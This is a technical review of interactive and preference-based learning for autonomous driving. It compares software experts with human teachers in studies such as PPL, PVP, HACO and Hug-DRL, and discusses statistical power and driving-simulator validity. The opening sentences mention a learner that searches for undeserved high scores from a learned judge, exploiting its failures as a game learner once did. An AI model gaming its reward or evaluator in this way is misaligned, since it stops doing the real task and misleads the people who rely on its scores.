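Sun and colleagues measured DriveJudge's agreement with people but did not test whether a learner improves by training on its scores. A learner trained this way would search for high scores, including undeserved ones, just as the Road Runner learner found the corner where its blocker failed.

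## Whether results with software experts carry over to people

Researchers use software experts to find out how well a learner drives after training, which training method is best, and how much of the teacher's time each method takes. One of these findings may hold for people even if the others don't. If every method's success rate were 20 percentage points lower with human teachers, the ranking would still be right. The ranking is enough to choose an algorithm, but anyone planning sessions with participants also needs a realistic estimate of the teacher's time.

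Few driving studies allow a direct comparison between software experts and people, because researchers who use both usually give them different tasks, as Gong and colleagues did with PRESA and Peng and colleagues did with their delivery robot. *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* (Xue, An and Yan) used software experts for simulated legged robots and human participants for MetaDrive. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) used people for driving in highway-env but software for a simulated humanoid, which is too hard for a person to control. The main exception is *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, which trained the same nine methods in MetaDrive with human participants and again with a software expert.

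### How predictive preference learning works

In predictive preference learning (PPL), the learner chooses an action and the software forecasts where the car will go if it repeats that action for ten steps, or one second. The screen shows the forecast as a line of dots, green if the path is safe and red if it leads to a collision. A participant who doesn't like the forecast drives for the next ten steps. Otherwise the learner drives, and then a new forecast appears.

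The forecast lets participants take over while the car is still safe, so the training recordings contain few of the dangerous states that the learner would have reached alone. PPL fills this gap by copying each correction into the forecast.

At every step of a takeover, the software records the participant's action $a_h$ and the action $a_n$ that the learner would have chosen. It also forecasts the next four states under $a_n$ and stores the same preference, $a_h$ over $a_n$, for the current state and each forecast state. A one-second takeover therefore produces 50 preference pairs, 40 of them for states the car never visited.

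The policy trains on these pairs and on the participant's recorded actions:

$$L=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(a_h|s)-\beta\log\pi(a_n|s)\big)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(a_h|s)\big]$$

The function $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability. The first term covers the preference pairs, and the second is ordinary behaviour cloning. The experiments use $\beta=0.1$. At that value, the preference loss is 0.58 for a policy that is ten times as likely to choose the correction as the rejected action, and 0.69 for a policy that is equally likely to choose either. Unlike PRESA, PPL needs no reference policy.

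The preference horizon is the number of forecast states that receive a copy of the participant's correction. Suppose the learner is heading for a traffic cone and the participant steers slightly left. A few tenths of a second later on the learner's path, steering slightly left would still help. After a full second, the car might be about to hit the cone, and only hard braking would help. A short horizon therefore leaves out dangerous states, while a long one attaches the wrong correction to them.

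The researchers express this trade-off as a bound on how much worse the learner is than its teacher:

$$J(\pi_h)-J(\pi_n)=O\big(\sqrt{\epsilon+\delta_{\text{pref}}}+\delta_{\text{dist}}\big)$$

$J$ is the expected total reward, and $\epsilon$ measures how much worse the trained policy fits the preference pairs than the teacher's own policy would. $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ is the difference between the states in the preference data and the states the learner visits when it drives alone. A longer horizon reduces this difference by adding states from the learner's likely path. $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ is the difference between the copied pairs and the pairs that the teacher and learner would have produced in those states, and it grows with the horizon.

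The bound doesn't determine the best horizon, so the researchers tried several. Success in MetaDrive rose as the horizon went from two to four steps, then levelled off and fell. With any horizon from three to five, PPL did better after 10,000 steps than PVP did after 15,000. They appear to have run these tests only with the software expert. The best horizon for people could differ, because someone who reacts late gives a correction suited to a later state than the one in which the mistake began.

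### The same nine methods with both kinds of teacher

The software expert, trained like the one in the AIM tests, completed 83 per cent of its test trips. It took over whenever the forecast contained a crash, a departure from the road or a very low average speed. The human teachers were five university students with driving licences and video game experience, who practised until they had completed ten drives in a row. Their own success rate was 95 per cent. The researchers trained each interactive method five times with each kind of teacher and tested each resulting policy on 50 trips without help.

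| Method | Who starts a takeover | Success, human teacher | Success, software expert | Steps driven by people | Steps driven by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPL | teacher | 0.76 | 0.81 | 2,900 | 1,800 |
| PVP | teacher | 0.46 | 0.56 | 4,900 | 2,500 |
| Thrifty-DAgger | learner | 0.45 | 0.49 | 3,200 | 2,900 |
| Ensemble-DAgger | learner | 0.36 | 0.41 | 3,800 | 3,200 |
| Intervention-weighted regression | teacher | 0.23 | 0.33 | 5,200 | 2,700 |
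| Generative adversarial imitation | nobody | 0.14 | 0.34 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| HACO | teacher | 0.11 | 0.36 | 6,300 | 2,600 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | teacher | 0.01 | 0.11 | 6,900 | 3,900 |
| Behaviour cloning | nobody | 0.00 | 0.12 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

All the interactive methods in the table ran for 10,000 steps. (PPL's software figures come from the ablation tests. In the main software comparison the researchers stopped PPL after 6,000 steps, when it had reached 0.80 with only 1,200 expert steps, but let its rivals run to 10,000.)

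Every method had a lower success rate with people, although the people were better drivers than the software. PPL's learner came within two points of its software teacher but fell 19 points short of its human ones. Late takeovers probably contributed. Zhu and colleagues saw people miss the moment to intervene, or wait to see whether the learner would recover, without being told to. But late takeovers can't be the whole explanation, because behaviour cloning and generative adversarial imitation involve no takeovers and still lost 12 and 20 points.

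The human driving itself must have been harder to learn from, probably because people are less consistent than a trained network. Schwager and colleagues similarly say that ordinary drivers can't be expected to intervene as consistently as these methods require.

**Ranking.** Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two rankings agree, from 1 for identical order to −1 for reversed order:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

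Here $n$ is the number of methods and $d$ is the difference between a method's two ranks. For the success rates of the nine methods, $\rho=1-60/720=0.92$. The top four methods rank the same with human and software teachers. Intervention-weighted regression is fifth and HACO seventh with people, and they swap places with software. The last two methods, Expert Intervention Learning and behaviour cloning, also swap places.

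These changes of rank are small, and with the software expert the methods in fifth to seventh place were only three points apart. HACO's 25-point drop in success rate with people matters more, and is the largest in the table. In the software results alone, HACO looked about equal to intervention-weighted regression, but with people it completed half as many trips.

PPL led PVP by 25 points with software experts and by 30 with people, so the study's main conclusion carried over. The high correlation depends partly on such large gaps. Software tests are less reliable for comparing methods that perform similarly. PVP led Thrifty-DAgger by seven points with software experts but by only one with people.

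When the seven interactive methods are ranked by how many steps the teacher had to drive, the rank correlation between software experts and people is only 0.43. People drove 1.1 to 1.2 times as many steps as the software expert when the learner decided when to ask for help, and 1.6 to 2.4 times as many when the teacher decided when to take over. PVP, in which the teacher decides, therefore needed fewer expert steps than Thrifty-DAgger, in which the learner decides, with software, but 1,700 more with people. Among the five methods in which the teacher decides, the order hardly changes.

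This suggests that the software's rule for stepping in was the unrealistic part. The rule reacted only to danger and slowness, but participants were told to correct illegal driving too, and driving they didn't like. They also began with one or two trips under full manual control, which may count towards their total. A learner that learns less from each correction keeps making mistakes, so some of the extra steps result from poorer learning rather than cause it. AIM has only been tested with software, but its learner also decides when to ask, so the pattern is mildly encouraging for it.

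The study had five participants and five runs per method, but the researchers don't state whether each participant supplied one run of every method, so it is unclear how many people contributed to each result. If one person did most of the training, the table compares the software expert mainly with that person. The researchers filmed a participant training PPL with about 1,800 steps of driving, the same as the software expert's average and far below the human average of 2,900.

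### Does PPL work for the same reason with people?

The researchers also removed or altered parts of PPL, again using only the software expert. With cloning alone, the success rate fell from 0.81 to 0.42. With the preference pairs alone, it fell to 0.04, because nothing kept the policy close to the expert's driving. Both halves of each pair evidently matter, since replacing the preferred actions with random ones lowered the rate to 0.45 and replacing the rejected actions lowered it to 0.38.

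The forecast didn't have to be very accurate. The standard version runs the simulator ahead, which wouldn't be possible on a real road. A simple model of the car's motion that treats all other traffic as stationary reached 0.78. PPL also still outperformed the other methods when the researchers added random errors up to a quarter the size of the predicted state.

PPL's display may also help explain its success with people. It shows participants what the learner is about to do, so they can take over sooner and with less strain. The software expert doesn't need the display because its rule checks the forecast directly. It is unclear whether participants saw the forecasts when they trained the other methods. If they didn't, part of PPL's 30-point lead over PVP may come from the display rather than the preference pairs. Training with people once with only the display and once with only the pairs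 would settle this.

### Neither kind of teacher is uniform

PVP's results depend heavily on which software or people teach it. In PPL's software comparison, PVP reached 0.56 after 10,000 steps. In the tests of AIM, Cai and colleagues report that it reached 0.62 after only 2,000 steps, with a similar expert but a different rule for when the expert steps in, and perhaps without PVP's value learning.

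The human results differ even more. Peng and colleagues used real participants in all their PVP sessions and reported success rates of 0.81 to 0.92 in MetaDrive after 40,000 steps. The students in the PPL study reached 0.46 after 10,000 steps. Xue and colleagues recruited students with little or no knowledge of MetaDrive, added random delays to the controls and sometimes sped up the simulation. PVP reached 0.17 after 20,000 steps under these conditions. A success rate from one group of people may therefore predict another group's success rate no better than a result from software does.

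Software can also help a learner in ways that people can't. Xue and colleagues tested RLIF, a method that penalises the action just before each takeover. In the robot tasks, the simulated teacher took over when a value function derived from the task's reward rated its action above the learner's, so each takeover gave the learner information about the reward. In one task, a learner whose teacher performed at about a fifth of expert level reached 89 per cent of expert level. In MetaDrive, where people decided when to take over, RLIF completed 19 per cent of trips. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but a beginner who drives poorly is unlikely to know exactly when their own action is better, as the simulated teacher did.

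Simulated people have also made systems look better in fields other than driving. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real users of AI assistants with 31 language models simulating users. The simulated users made the tasks easier, which raised the assistants' success rates. They also gave uniformly positive feedback where real people expressed dissatisfaction.

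### Synthetic labels against human ones

For feedback on recorded driving, the closest equivalent to the PPL comparison gave the opposite result. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, trained the same learning algorithm in three ways in the driving simulator SMARTS. One version used a carefully written reward with eight factors. The second used synthetic preference labels computed from that reward, and the third used labels from paid crowd workers. These are the success rates over three random seeds:

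| Task | Written reward | Synthetic labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Left turn | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Cutting in | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Most of the human advantage comes from the left turn, where even direct training on the reward reached only 0.53. The reward was evidently a poor guide to completing this manoeuvre, and labels computed from it shared its faults, whereas the crowd workers judged the driving itself. In the PPL study, by contrast, the software expert was competent at the task the researchers tested. Results from software feedback can therefore be too high or too low, depending partly on how well the software's built-in goal matches the test.

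However, the researchers showed the crowd workers five examples that they had labelled and explained, and discarded labels from workers who did badly on check questions. In a trial on the left turn, these measures raised agreement with the researchers' own labels to 98 per cent. Labels from untrained people might not have worked as well.

Yuan and colleagues also found that methods can rank differently with human labels than with synthetic ones. In nine simulated walking and running tasks, they combined three learning algorithms with two designs of reward network. The best of the six combinations with synthetic labels scored 74.8 on average. With human labels it scored 51.9 and came fifth, so a researcher who had chosen it on synthetic labels would have missed four better options. The rank correlation between the synthetic and human results was 0.37, compared with 0.92 for the driving methods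 in the PPL study. Six combinations and three seeds are too few to estimate the 0.37 precisely.

In other work on robot tasks, switching between human and synthetic labels also helped some methods and harmed others, which is how rankings come to differ. The baselines in *Preference Transformer* (2023) did better with synthetic labels than with human ones on some easy tasks. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one baseline did much worse with synthetic labels, while two other methods performed about the same with both.

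Some evidence also points to small differences between human and synthetic labels. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), researchers trained simulated robots on 700 human comparisons and on various numbers of synthetic ones. Depending on the task, a human label was between half as useful as a synthetic label and equally useful. In one task the human labels were clearly better, apparently because people were told to prefer robots that stood upright. However, each human result came from a single run.

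In the more recent *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants rated recorded behaviour. The method performed almost the same with their ratings as with simulated ones, even though the participants often gave different ratings to recordings that had earned similar rewards.

When software and a person disagree, the person isn't always right. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) compared computed labels with a human annotator's on recordings of real driving. The two sets differed moderately, and the software flagged some unsafe states that the annotator had missed.

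### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

The PPL experiments with human participants and with a software expert differed in more than the kind of teacher. The participants were better drivers than the software expert, had broader instructions about when to step in, and needed time to react. Any of these differences could have changed the results. A fairer test would use a software expert about as skilled as the participants, and give both teachers the same maps, training length, settings and grounds for taking over. Settings such as the preference horizon need particular care, because a value chosen using the software expert favours the software expert in the comparison.

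Researchers could then test timing and driving separately. In one condition, a person would decide when to take over and the software would drive. In another, the software would decide when to take over and the person would drive. If success dropped mainly in the first condition, software experts would need timing more like a person's, and if it dropped mainly in the second, they would need to drive more like people.

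Some of these human traits are easy to add to software experts. Zhu and colleagues varied the delay of the software expert that supervised their humanoid, keeping the amount of expert data the same. The learner's average reward fell from 4,165 with short delays to 3,343 with long ones. For preference labels, *B-Pref* (2021) provides simulated teachers that make random mistakes, skip questions or give most weight to the end of a clip. Researchers would still need to compare such teachers with real people on the same task, because the teachers may make realistic kinds of mistakes far more or less often than people do.

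Every participant should also train every method, in random order, so that a good or bad teacher affects all the methods alike. A PPL session takes about 12 minutes, so five participants could train three methods twice each in six hours of driving in total. The experiments with software experts need several experts too.

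## How much results vary from person to person

HACO, the takeover method that achieved the 83 per cent success rate in the opening example, did far worse in two later studies. When Peng and colleagues ran it again as a comparison for PVP, it completed 14 per cent of its test trips. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (PPL) reported 11 per cent. Both studies included researchers who had developed HACO, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the lower results.

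| | Li and colleagues | Peng and colleagues | PPL study |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACO's success rate | 0.83 | 0.139 | 0.11 |
| Training steps | 30,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Steps the participant drove | 8,300 | 19,200 | 6,300 |
| Control device | steering wheel | keyboard | gamepad or keyboard |
| Runs of HACO | 3 | apparently 1 | 5 |
| Success of intervention-weighted regression | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
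| Human drivers' own success rate | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The ranking of the methods also changed, with HACO leading intervention-weighted regression by 19 points in the first study and trailing it by 33 in the second.

### Why the cause is hard to isolate

Chance differences between runs can't explain the fall. HACO's three original runs had a standard deviation of 0.04, so if results follow a bell curve, a fourth run under the same conditions should almost always score above 0.63. The conditions must have changed, and there are at least four possible explanations for how.

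The first is the training budget, which may have mattered in the PPL study because training stopped after 10,000 steps. However, Peng and colleagues trained HACO for longer than Li and colleagues did.

The control device is another possible explanation. It made little difference to PVP, but HACO may be more sensitive to it, because people tend to give extreme commands with keys and HACO puts no limit on the values it learns for those commands.

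The code may also have differed. Li and colleagues used the RLlib software library, while Peng and colleagues wrote most of their code with another library, Stable-Baselines3. However, Peng and colleagues took the results for "various baselines" in MetaDrive from HACO's published code, and HACO may have been one of those baselines. The PPL study also used the same ten-step interval for all the interactive methods, which apparently prevented participants from handing back control as soon as the car was safe.

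Finally, the participants probably differed between studies. The human drivers in all three studies completed nearly all their own trips, so poor driving is unlikely to be the problem. But a good driver may still take over at unhelpful moments. When Li and colleagues asked for rarer and longer takeovers, HACO's success rate fell by 43 points. That was a single run, but if people's natural habits differ as much as those two instructions did, the choice of participant could account for more than half of the fall between studies.

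In the PPL study, HACO reached 0.36 with a software expert as the teacher and no person or control device involved. This is still 47 points below the original result, so the budget, the code or the ten-step interval probably explains a good part of the difference, unless the software expert was a much worse teacher than Li and colleagues' participants.

To separate these causes, researchers could ask the same people to train HACO with a wheel and with a keyboard, using each version of the code. Testing the learner after 10,000, 30,000 and 40,000 steps would let them compare step budgets without extra sessions. Each participant would need four sessions of 67 minutes, or about four and a half hours in total.

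### How few people took part

Li and colleagues do not say whether the same person did all three HACO runs. The standard deviation of 0.04 comes from only three runs, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.25. They ran each of the other takeover methods only once, so the spread for those methods can't be estimated.

Peng and colleagues recruited five students and randomised the order of devices, tasks and algorithms for each student, so that practice would not favour whichever method came last. They don't break down the driving results by person, and they report no spread for the other takeover methods.

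The five students disagreed somewhat in their questionnaire answers. On a five-point scale, they rated human-gated DAgger's performance 2.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0. On stress, where a higher score means less stress, PVP scored 4.7 and intervention-weighted regression 4.5, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.5. PVP scored highest, but its 0.2 lead is too small to establish with five people.

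The PPL study also had five students. The researchers write that experiments with people "exhibit high variability between trials", but their results don't show this clearly. The average standard deviation was 0.08 with human teachers and 0.07 with the software expert, leaving out HACO and Expert Intervention Learning, which did so badly with people that their scores had little room to vary. If people differed greatly as teachers, the first figure should be clearly higher.

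The students may have been similar as teachers, or one or two of them may have done most of the runs. Five runs per method are also too few to establish how much the teachers differed. A rough calculation shows that, even if every run had a different teacher, these figures are compatible with a between-person standard deviation of about 0.1.

### How reporting the best checkpoint inflates scores

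Peng and colleagues tested copies of the policy saved during training, called checkpoints, and reported the best one from each run. Some checkpoints do better than others just because they drew easier test trips, and this rule picks out the lucky ones. With ten equally good checkpoints, the best test result is on average

$$p+1.54\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the true success rate and $n$ is the number of test trips for each checkpoint. Assume that $p$ is 0.60 and $n$ is 50. The square root is then 0.069, and the reported success rate would be about 0.71. (Peng and colleagues say only that they tested each checkpoint several times, so these inputs are illustrative.)

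The inflation is smaller for very good policies. A policy with a true success rate of 0.90 would have a reported rate of about 0.97. The rule therefore makes a mediocre method look closer to a good one. It also favours methods with longer training runs, if researchers save checkpoints at the same interval for every method.

Scoring each learner by the best of its ten test results can also hide differences between people. One participant's learner might peak early and then get worse, while another's improves steadily to the same level, and both would receive the same score. Scores also vary less by chance from run to run, because the best of ten results has a standard deviation about 40 per cent smaller than that of a single result.

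None of this explains HACO's fall, since the 0.139 already came from the best checkpoint. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the checkpoint on one set of roads and reporting its success rate on another.

### Hug-DRL: a study with 40 participants

For *Toward Human-in-the-loop AI* (2023), Wu, Huang and colleagues recruited 40 people aged 21 to 34 and concluded that participants' skill hardly matters. Their method is human-guidance-based deep reinforcement learning (Hug-DRL). The learner controlled only the steering of a car on a two-lane road in CARLA, and had to overtake three slower vehicles and avoid pedestrians.

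Participants took over by turning the steering wheel more than five degrees. The software returned control to the learner once the wheel had been still for 0.2 seconds. This return rule could itself create differences between people, because someone who holds the wheel steady during a correction loses control sooner than someone who keeps making small adjustments.

Unlike HACO and PVP, Hug-DRL trains on a written reward. The participant's steering enters the training of the policy as an extra term:

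$$L=\mathbb{E}\big[-Q(s,\mu(s))+\omega\,(a_h-\mu(s))^2\big]$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is the learner's choice of steering and $a_h$ is the participant's. The second term applies only during takeovers and pulls the learner towards what the participant did. Its weight for a single step is

$$\omega=\lambda^k\Big(\max\big[e^{\,Q(s,a_h)-Q(s,\mu(s))},\,1\big]-1\Big)$$

where $k$ is the number of the training trip and $\lambda$ is slightly less than 1, so human guidance counts for less as training goes on. Suppose the participant's action has a value 0.5 higher than the learner's. Early in training the weight is $e^{0.5}-1=0.65$. If the participant's action has a lower value than the learner's, the weight is zero and the policy doesn't copy it.

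This is why Wu and colleagues expected the method to tolerate unskilled participants. But the filter relies on the learner's value estimates, which are least accurate early in training, when the guidance has the most weight. The car also carries out poor human actions, even if they later receive little weight.

The 40 participants were divided among several experiments. Ten people with driving licences practised for 30 minutes, then trained learners with Hug-DRL and two other takeover methods. They could intervene in 30 of every 100 trips, and the screens were off for the rest. After more practice, the same ten used Hug-DRL again while watching every trip. Another ten people, five of them without licences, did the same without any practice. Fifteen more corrected a learner that could already drive.

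### What Hug-DRL shows about differences between people

People differed considerably in how often they intervened. When the ten practised participants watched every trip, they steered for an average of 25 per cent of the steps, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, about a third of the average. In HACO's three runs, the standard deviation was 6 per cent of the average. If one person did all three runs, that could help explain the smaller variation, though the interfaces and tasks also differed.

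In the first experiment, the results with Hug-DRL were very consistent across the ten participants. The average trip lasted 93 steps, with a standard deviation of 2. Ten runs without guidance, which differed only by chance, averaged 44 steps with a standard deviation of 17. The consistency with Hug-DRL may be partly because a trip ends at the finishing line, so good learners all have trips of similar length.

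The experiment with fifteen people shows that the variation also depends on the algorithm. Each of them corrected the already trained learner for ten trips under three methods, and the learner then drove 20 trips alone:

| Method | How it used the participant's steering | Reward per trip when driving alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hug-DRL | trained the value function, and the policy with a varying weight | 0.92 ± 0.35 |
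| Intervention-aided learning | trained the value function, and the policy with a fixed weight | 0.76 ± 0.50 |
| Human-intervention learning | trained only the value function | 0.19 ± 1.01 |

The same fifteen people taught all three methods, but the standard deviation was almost three times as large for the last as for Hug-DRL. An estimate of between-person variance for one method may therefore be badly wrong for another.

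Even with ten or more participants, the ranking of similar methods can change. In *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021), an earlier version of the study, Wu, Huang and colleagues reported that intervention-aided learning earned more reward than human-intervention learning when training began from scratch. It earned less in the 2023 version, possibly because that version penalised both methods for takeovers. Hug-DRL ranked first in both versions.

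The tests of the finished policies are less informative about differences between people. Hug-DRL completed every trip in five new scenarios, compared with 85 per cent for the unguided learner, 77 per cent for human-intervention learning and 65 per cent for intervention-aided learning. These percentages are consistent with 26 test trips per method, which suggests that Wu and colleagues tested one policy for each. If so, even this study doesn't show how much finished policies differ from one teacher to another.

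### Does practice make a better teacher?

Wu and colleagues compared the ten practised participants with the ten unpractised ones, using the average reward during training:

| Part of the training session | Practised | Unpractised |
|---|---|---|
| Participant steering | −0.03 ± 0.41 | −0.46 ± 0.42 |
| Learner steering | −0.26 ± 0.18 | −0.49 ± 0.18 |
| Whole session | −0.21 ± 0.14 | −0.48 ± 0.17 |

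The practised group did better throughout. Wu and colleagues report that the difference over the whole session was not significant (p = 0.11) and conclude that the method requires no specific proficiency, experience or qualifications.

This conclusion is weak because failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that two groups are equal. The test was also a poor choice for the question. The supplement to the 2021 version shows that the p-value comes from comparing three groups, the third being ten runs with no human guidance. The test ranked all 30 runs by reward, from 1 for the lowest to 30 for the highest. The reported differences imply average ranks of 24.4 for practised participants, 16.6 for unpractised ones and 5.5 for the unguided runs. Ten runs can't have an average rank below 5.5, so every unguided run earned less reward than every guided one.

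The ten poor runs widen the overall spread of ranks, and the test measures the gap between the two human groups against that spread. Its threshold for significance is also stricter because it makes three comparisons at once. Comparing the two human groups directly gives a very different result. Pairing each practised participant with each unpractised one gives 100 pairs, and the average ranks imply that the practised participant's run earned more reward in 89 of them. The Mann-Whitney test, which counts such pairs, gives a p-value of about 0.002.

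The whole-session figure includes the participants' own steering, so it partly measures how well they drove. But the same calculation for the parts where the learner steered gives 80 pairs out of 100 and a p-value of about 0.02. Practised participants apparently both drove and taught better.

Practice may not be the only cause of the gap between the practised and unpractised groups. All ten practised participants had licences, compared with five of the unpractised ones, and the practised group had already trained several learners in the first experiment. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference between people with and without licences, but with five people in each group, they would usually detect only a difference of about two standard deviations or more. Even the large gap between the practised and unpractised groups was only about 1.7 standard deviations.

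In the study, unpractised people, half of whom could not legally drive, still helped the learner do better during training than it did alone. Researchers who need many participants could reasonably recruit beginners, but beginners may not get the same results as people who have practised.

### Why more seeds can't replace more people

A random seed determines such things as the learner's initial network weights and the traffic it meets. A simple model separates its effect from the teacher's:

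$$y_{ij}=\mu+p_i+e_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the success rate in run $j$ with person $i$, and $\mu$ is the average over everyone who might have taken part. The term $p_i$ is how much better or worse than average this person's learners turn out, and $e_{ij}$ is what changes from one run to the next. With $m$ people and $k$ runs each, the average result has a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma_p^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{mk}$$

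where $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation between people and $\sigma_e$ the standard deviation between runs by the same person. More runs per person reduce only the second part. The first falls only if more people take part.

The within-person correlation, $\rho=\sigma_p^2/(\sigma_p^2+\sigma_e^2)$, measures how alike one person's runs are. It determines how many independent runs the data are worth:

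$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{mk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

If five people do four runs each and the correlation between runs by the same person is 0.5, the 20 runs are equivalent to $20/2.5=8$ independent ones. Even with hundreds of runs each, five people could not provide the equivalent of more than ten independent runs, whereas twenty people doing one run each would provide 20. If one person did all three of HACO's original runs, they were equivalent to only 1.5 independent runs under the same assumption.

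None of the three MetaDrive studies reports its results by person, so nobody can calculate the correlation for them. Listing which participant produced each run would be enough to make this possible.

The number of people needed also depends on the size of the difference that researchers want to detect. For two separate groups, with the usual 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, the number per group is approximately

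$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the true difference and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation within each group. Assume that two methods differ by 0.10 in success rate and that the between-person standard deviation is also 0.10. The formula then gives about 16 people per group, or 32 in total. This assumes that each person does enough runs for chance differences between seeds to average out. With one run each and a seed standard deviation of 0.08, it rises to about 26 per group.

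Small studies can still detect large differences. PPL led PVP by 0.30 with human teachers. Under the first set of assumptions, two people per group would be enough to detect that lead, while a lead of 0.05 would require 63 per group.

Far fewer participants are needed if each one trains both methods, because a good teacher raises both results. With a total standard deviation of 0.10 and a correlation of 0.5 between a person's two results, about eight people in total would be enough, or perhaps ten with a correction for small samples. The reduction is smaller if some people teach one method well and the other badly, which the results with fifteen participants suggest can happen.

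Under the same assumptions, including a between-person standard deviation of 0.10, two randomly chosen people would typically differ by about 0.1. A difference of 0.69, the size of HACO's fall from 0.83 to 0.139, would be almost impossible. Differences between people could be the main cause only if they are several times larger when people teach HACO, or if the combination of HACO and the keyboard works particularly badly for some people.

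### When the variation is disagreement about good driving

Researchers comparing algorithms can treat differences between participants as noise and reduce it by averaging over many people. But if a study is meant to help decide how a car should drive, those differences may be what it needs to measure. One participant might leave a three-second gap to the car ahead and another a one-second gap because their preferences differ, not because either made a mistake.

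The instructions in these studies invited such differences. Peng and colleagues encouraged participants to take over whenever the learner did something they wouldn't do themselves. Participants in the PPL study were to put safety and completing the trip first, then guide the learner towards their personal preferences. Both studies judged learners mainly by how many trips they completed, so successfully teaching a slow, careful style would not improve a learner's score, and could lower it if the learner ran out of time.

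Hug-DRL's reward raises a similar problem because it deducts points for driving near either edge of the road and for sudden steering. A participant who likes to keep well to one side would look less skilled, even if the learner had copied that preference perfectly. Such preferences could explain some of the difference between practised and unpractised people, although collisions, which are not a matter of preference, also reduce the reward.

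Averaging real preferences can also produce a policy that suits nobody. Suppose one participant steers left around a parked van, with a steering value of −0.3, and another steers right, with a value of 0.3. A policy trained to imitate both by minimizing squared error learns the average, 0, and drives into the van. Testing an algorithm on many people gives a better estimate of how well it works, but training one learner on their pooled takeovers could make this problem worse.

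Repeated sessions would help separate preference from error. If one person's learners always pass on the left and another's always on the right, the difference is probably a stable preference. If the side changes from session to session, chance is a better explanation. Stable differences can still come from skill, since a clumsy driver may be clumsy every time, so researchers could ask participants to rate one another's learners without knowing who trained them. If nearly everyone prefers the same few learners, the people who trained them are better teachers. If most people prefer the learner they trained themselves, they disagree about how to drive, and a single average score would hide their disagreement.

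## Whether feedback given in a simulator is realistic

The participants in the MetaDrive and CARLA studies all knew that nobody could get hurt. Someone who lets a simulated car drift towards a lorry risks only a poor result. On a real road, the same person might step in earlier or correct the car differently. A learner trained on feedback from a simulator could therefore learn to drive the way people do when a crash can't hurt anyone.

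Simulators can be unrealistic in three ways, and fixing one does not fix the others. The picture or the motion of the car may be wrong, so that participants misjudge speed and distance. The other vehicles may not behave as if people were driving them. And participants may drive differently because they know the danger isn't real.

### What drivers do differently in a simulator

Human-factors researchers, who study drivers rather than driving programs, test simulators by comparing them with roads. *Beyond Basics* explains the two standards they use. A simulator has absolute validity for a measure such as speed if drivers produce the same values in it as on the road. It has relative validity if a change in conditions has the same effect in both places. People might drive too fast in a simulator whether drunk or sober, for example, and the simulator could still show correctly what alcohol does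 to their speed. With $x(c)$ for the average of the measure under condition $c$, the two standards are roughly

$$\text{absolute: } x_{\text{sim}}(c)=x_{\text{road}}(c)$$

$$\text{relative: } x_{\text{sim}}(c_2)-x_{\text{sim}}(c_1)\ \text{ has the same sign as }\ x_{\text{road}}(c_2)-x_{\text{road}}(c_1)$$

A simulator at the Beijing University of Technology meets only the weaker standard for speed. According to *Evaluation of the effects of school zone signs and markings*, speeds in it varied almost exactly as they did on a real road, with a correlation of 0.990, but were about 24 km/h higher on average. Drivers in experiments with the same simulator still gave its sense of speed 7.7 out of 10 for realism in about 200 questionnaires, so a simulator can apparently feel realistic even when people drive much faster in it than on a real road.

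The same simulator can also be valid for one part of driving and not for another. For *Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance*, volunteers drove on a road and in a simulator after taking a placebo or dronabinol, a form of the active ingredient in cannabis:

| Measure | Road, placebo | Simulator, placebo | Road, 20 mg | Simulator, 20 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
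| Weaving within the lane | 19.6 cm | 20.3 cm | 22.1 cm | 23.3 cm |
| Delay in responding to the car ahead | 2.8 s | 2.3 s | 3.2 s | 2.7 s |
| Strength of the response (gain) | 1.22 | 1.01 | 1.30 | 0.99 |

Drivers weaved nearly the same amount on the road and in the simulator, and the drug increased weaving by 2.5 cm and 3.0 cm respectively. When following another car, however, drivers in the simulator responded to changes in its speed about half a second sooner and less strongly. The car-following figures come from only about a dozen people, but a learner taught in this simulator might still learn more realistic lane keeping than car following.

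Other simulators distort lane keeping too. In *Comparing Truck Driving Performance in a Simulator and Instrumented Vehicle*, truck drivers left their lane 0.48 times a minute in the simulator and 0.19 times a minute on the road. *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* covers 44 direct comparisons of simulated and real driving. About half found absolute or relative validity, and a third found neither. The link between a simulator's realism and its validity was not straightforward, so better equipment doesn't guarantee more natural driving.

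These figures describe driving without emergencies, whereas many takeovers happen when something is about to go wrong. In *Car drivers coping with hazardous events in real versus simulated situations*, Gemonet, Bougard and colleagues (2021) had 41 people drive at set speeds in a simulator on a moving platform. Of these, 28 had driven a real car round the same track a few weeks earlier. Twice in each session, a gym ball one metre across rolled into the road just ahead. Drivers kept their speed equally well in both, but they braked for the ball 20 per cent more often in the simulator. They showed signs of stress only in the real car, where their heart rate rose by five beats a minute and their breathing rate by two breaths a minute.

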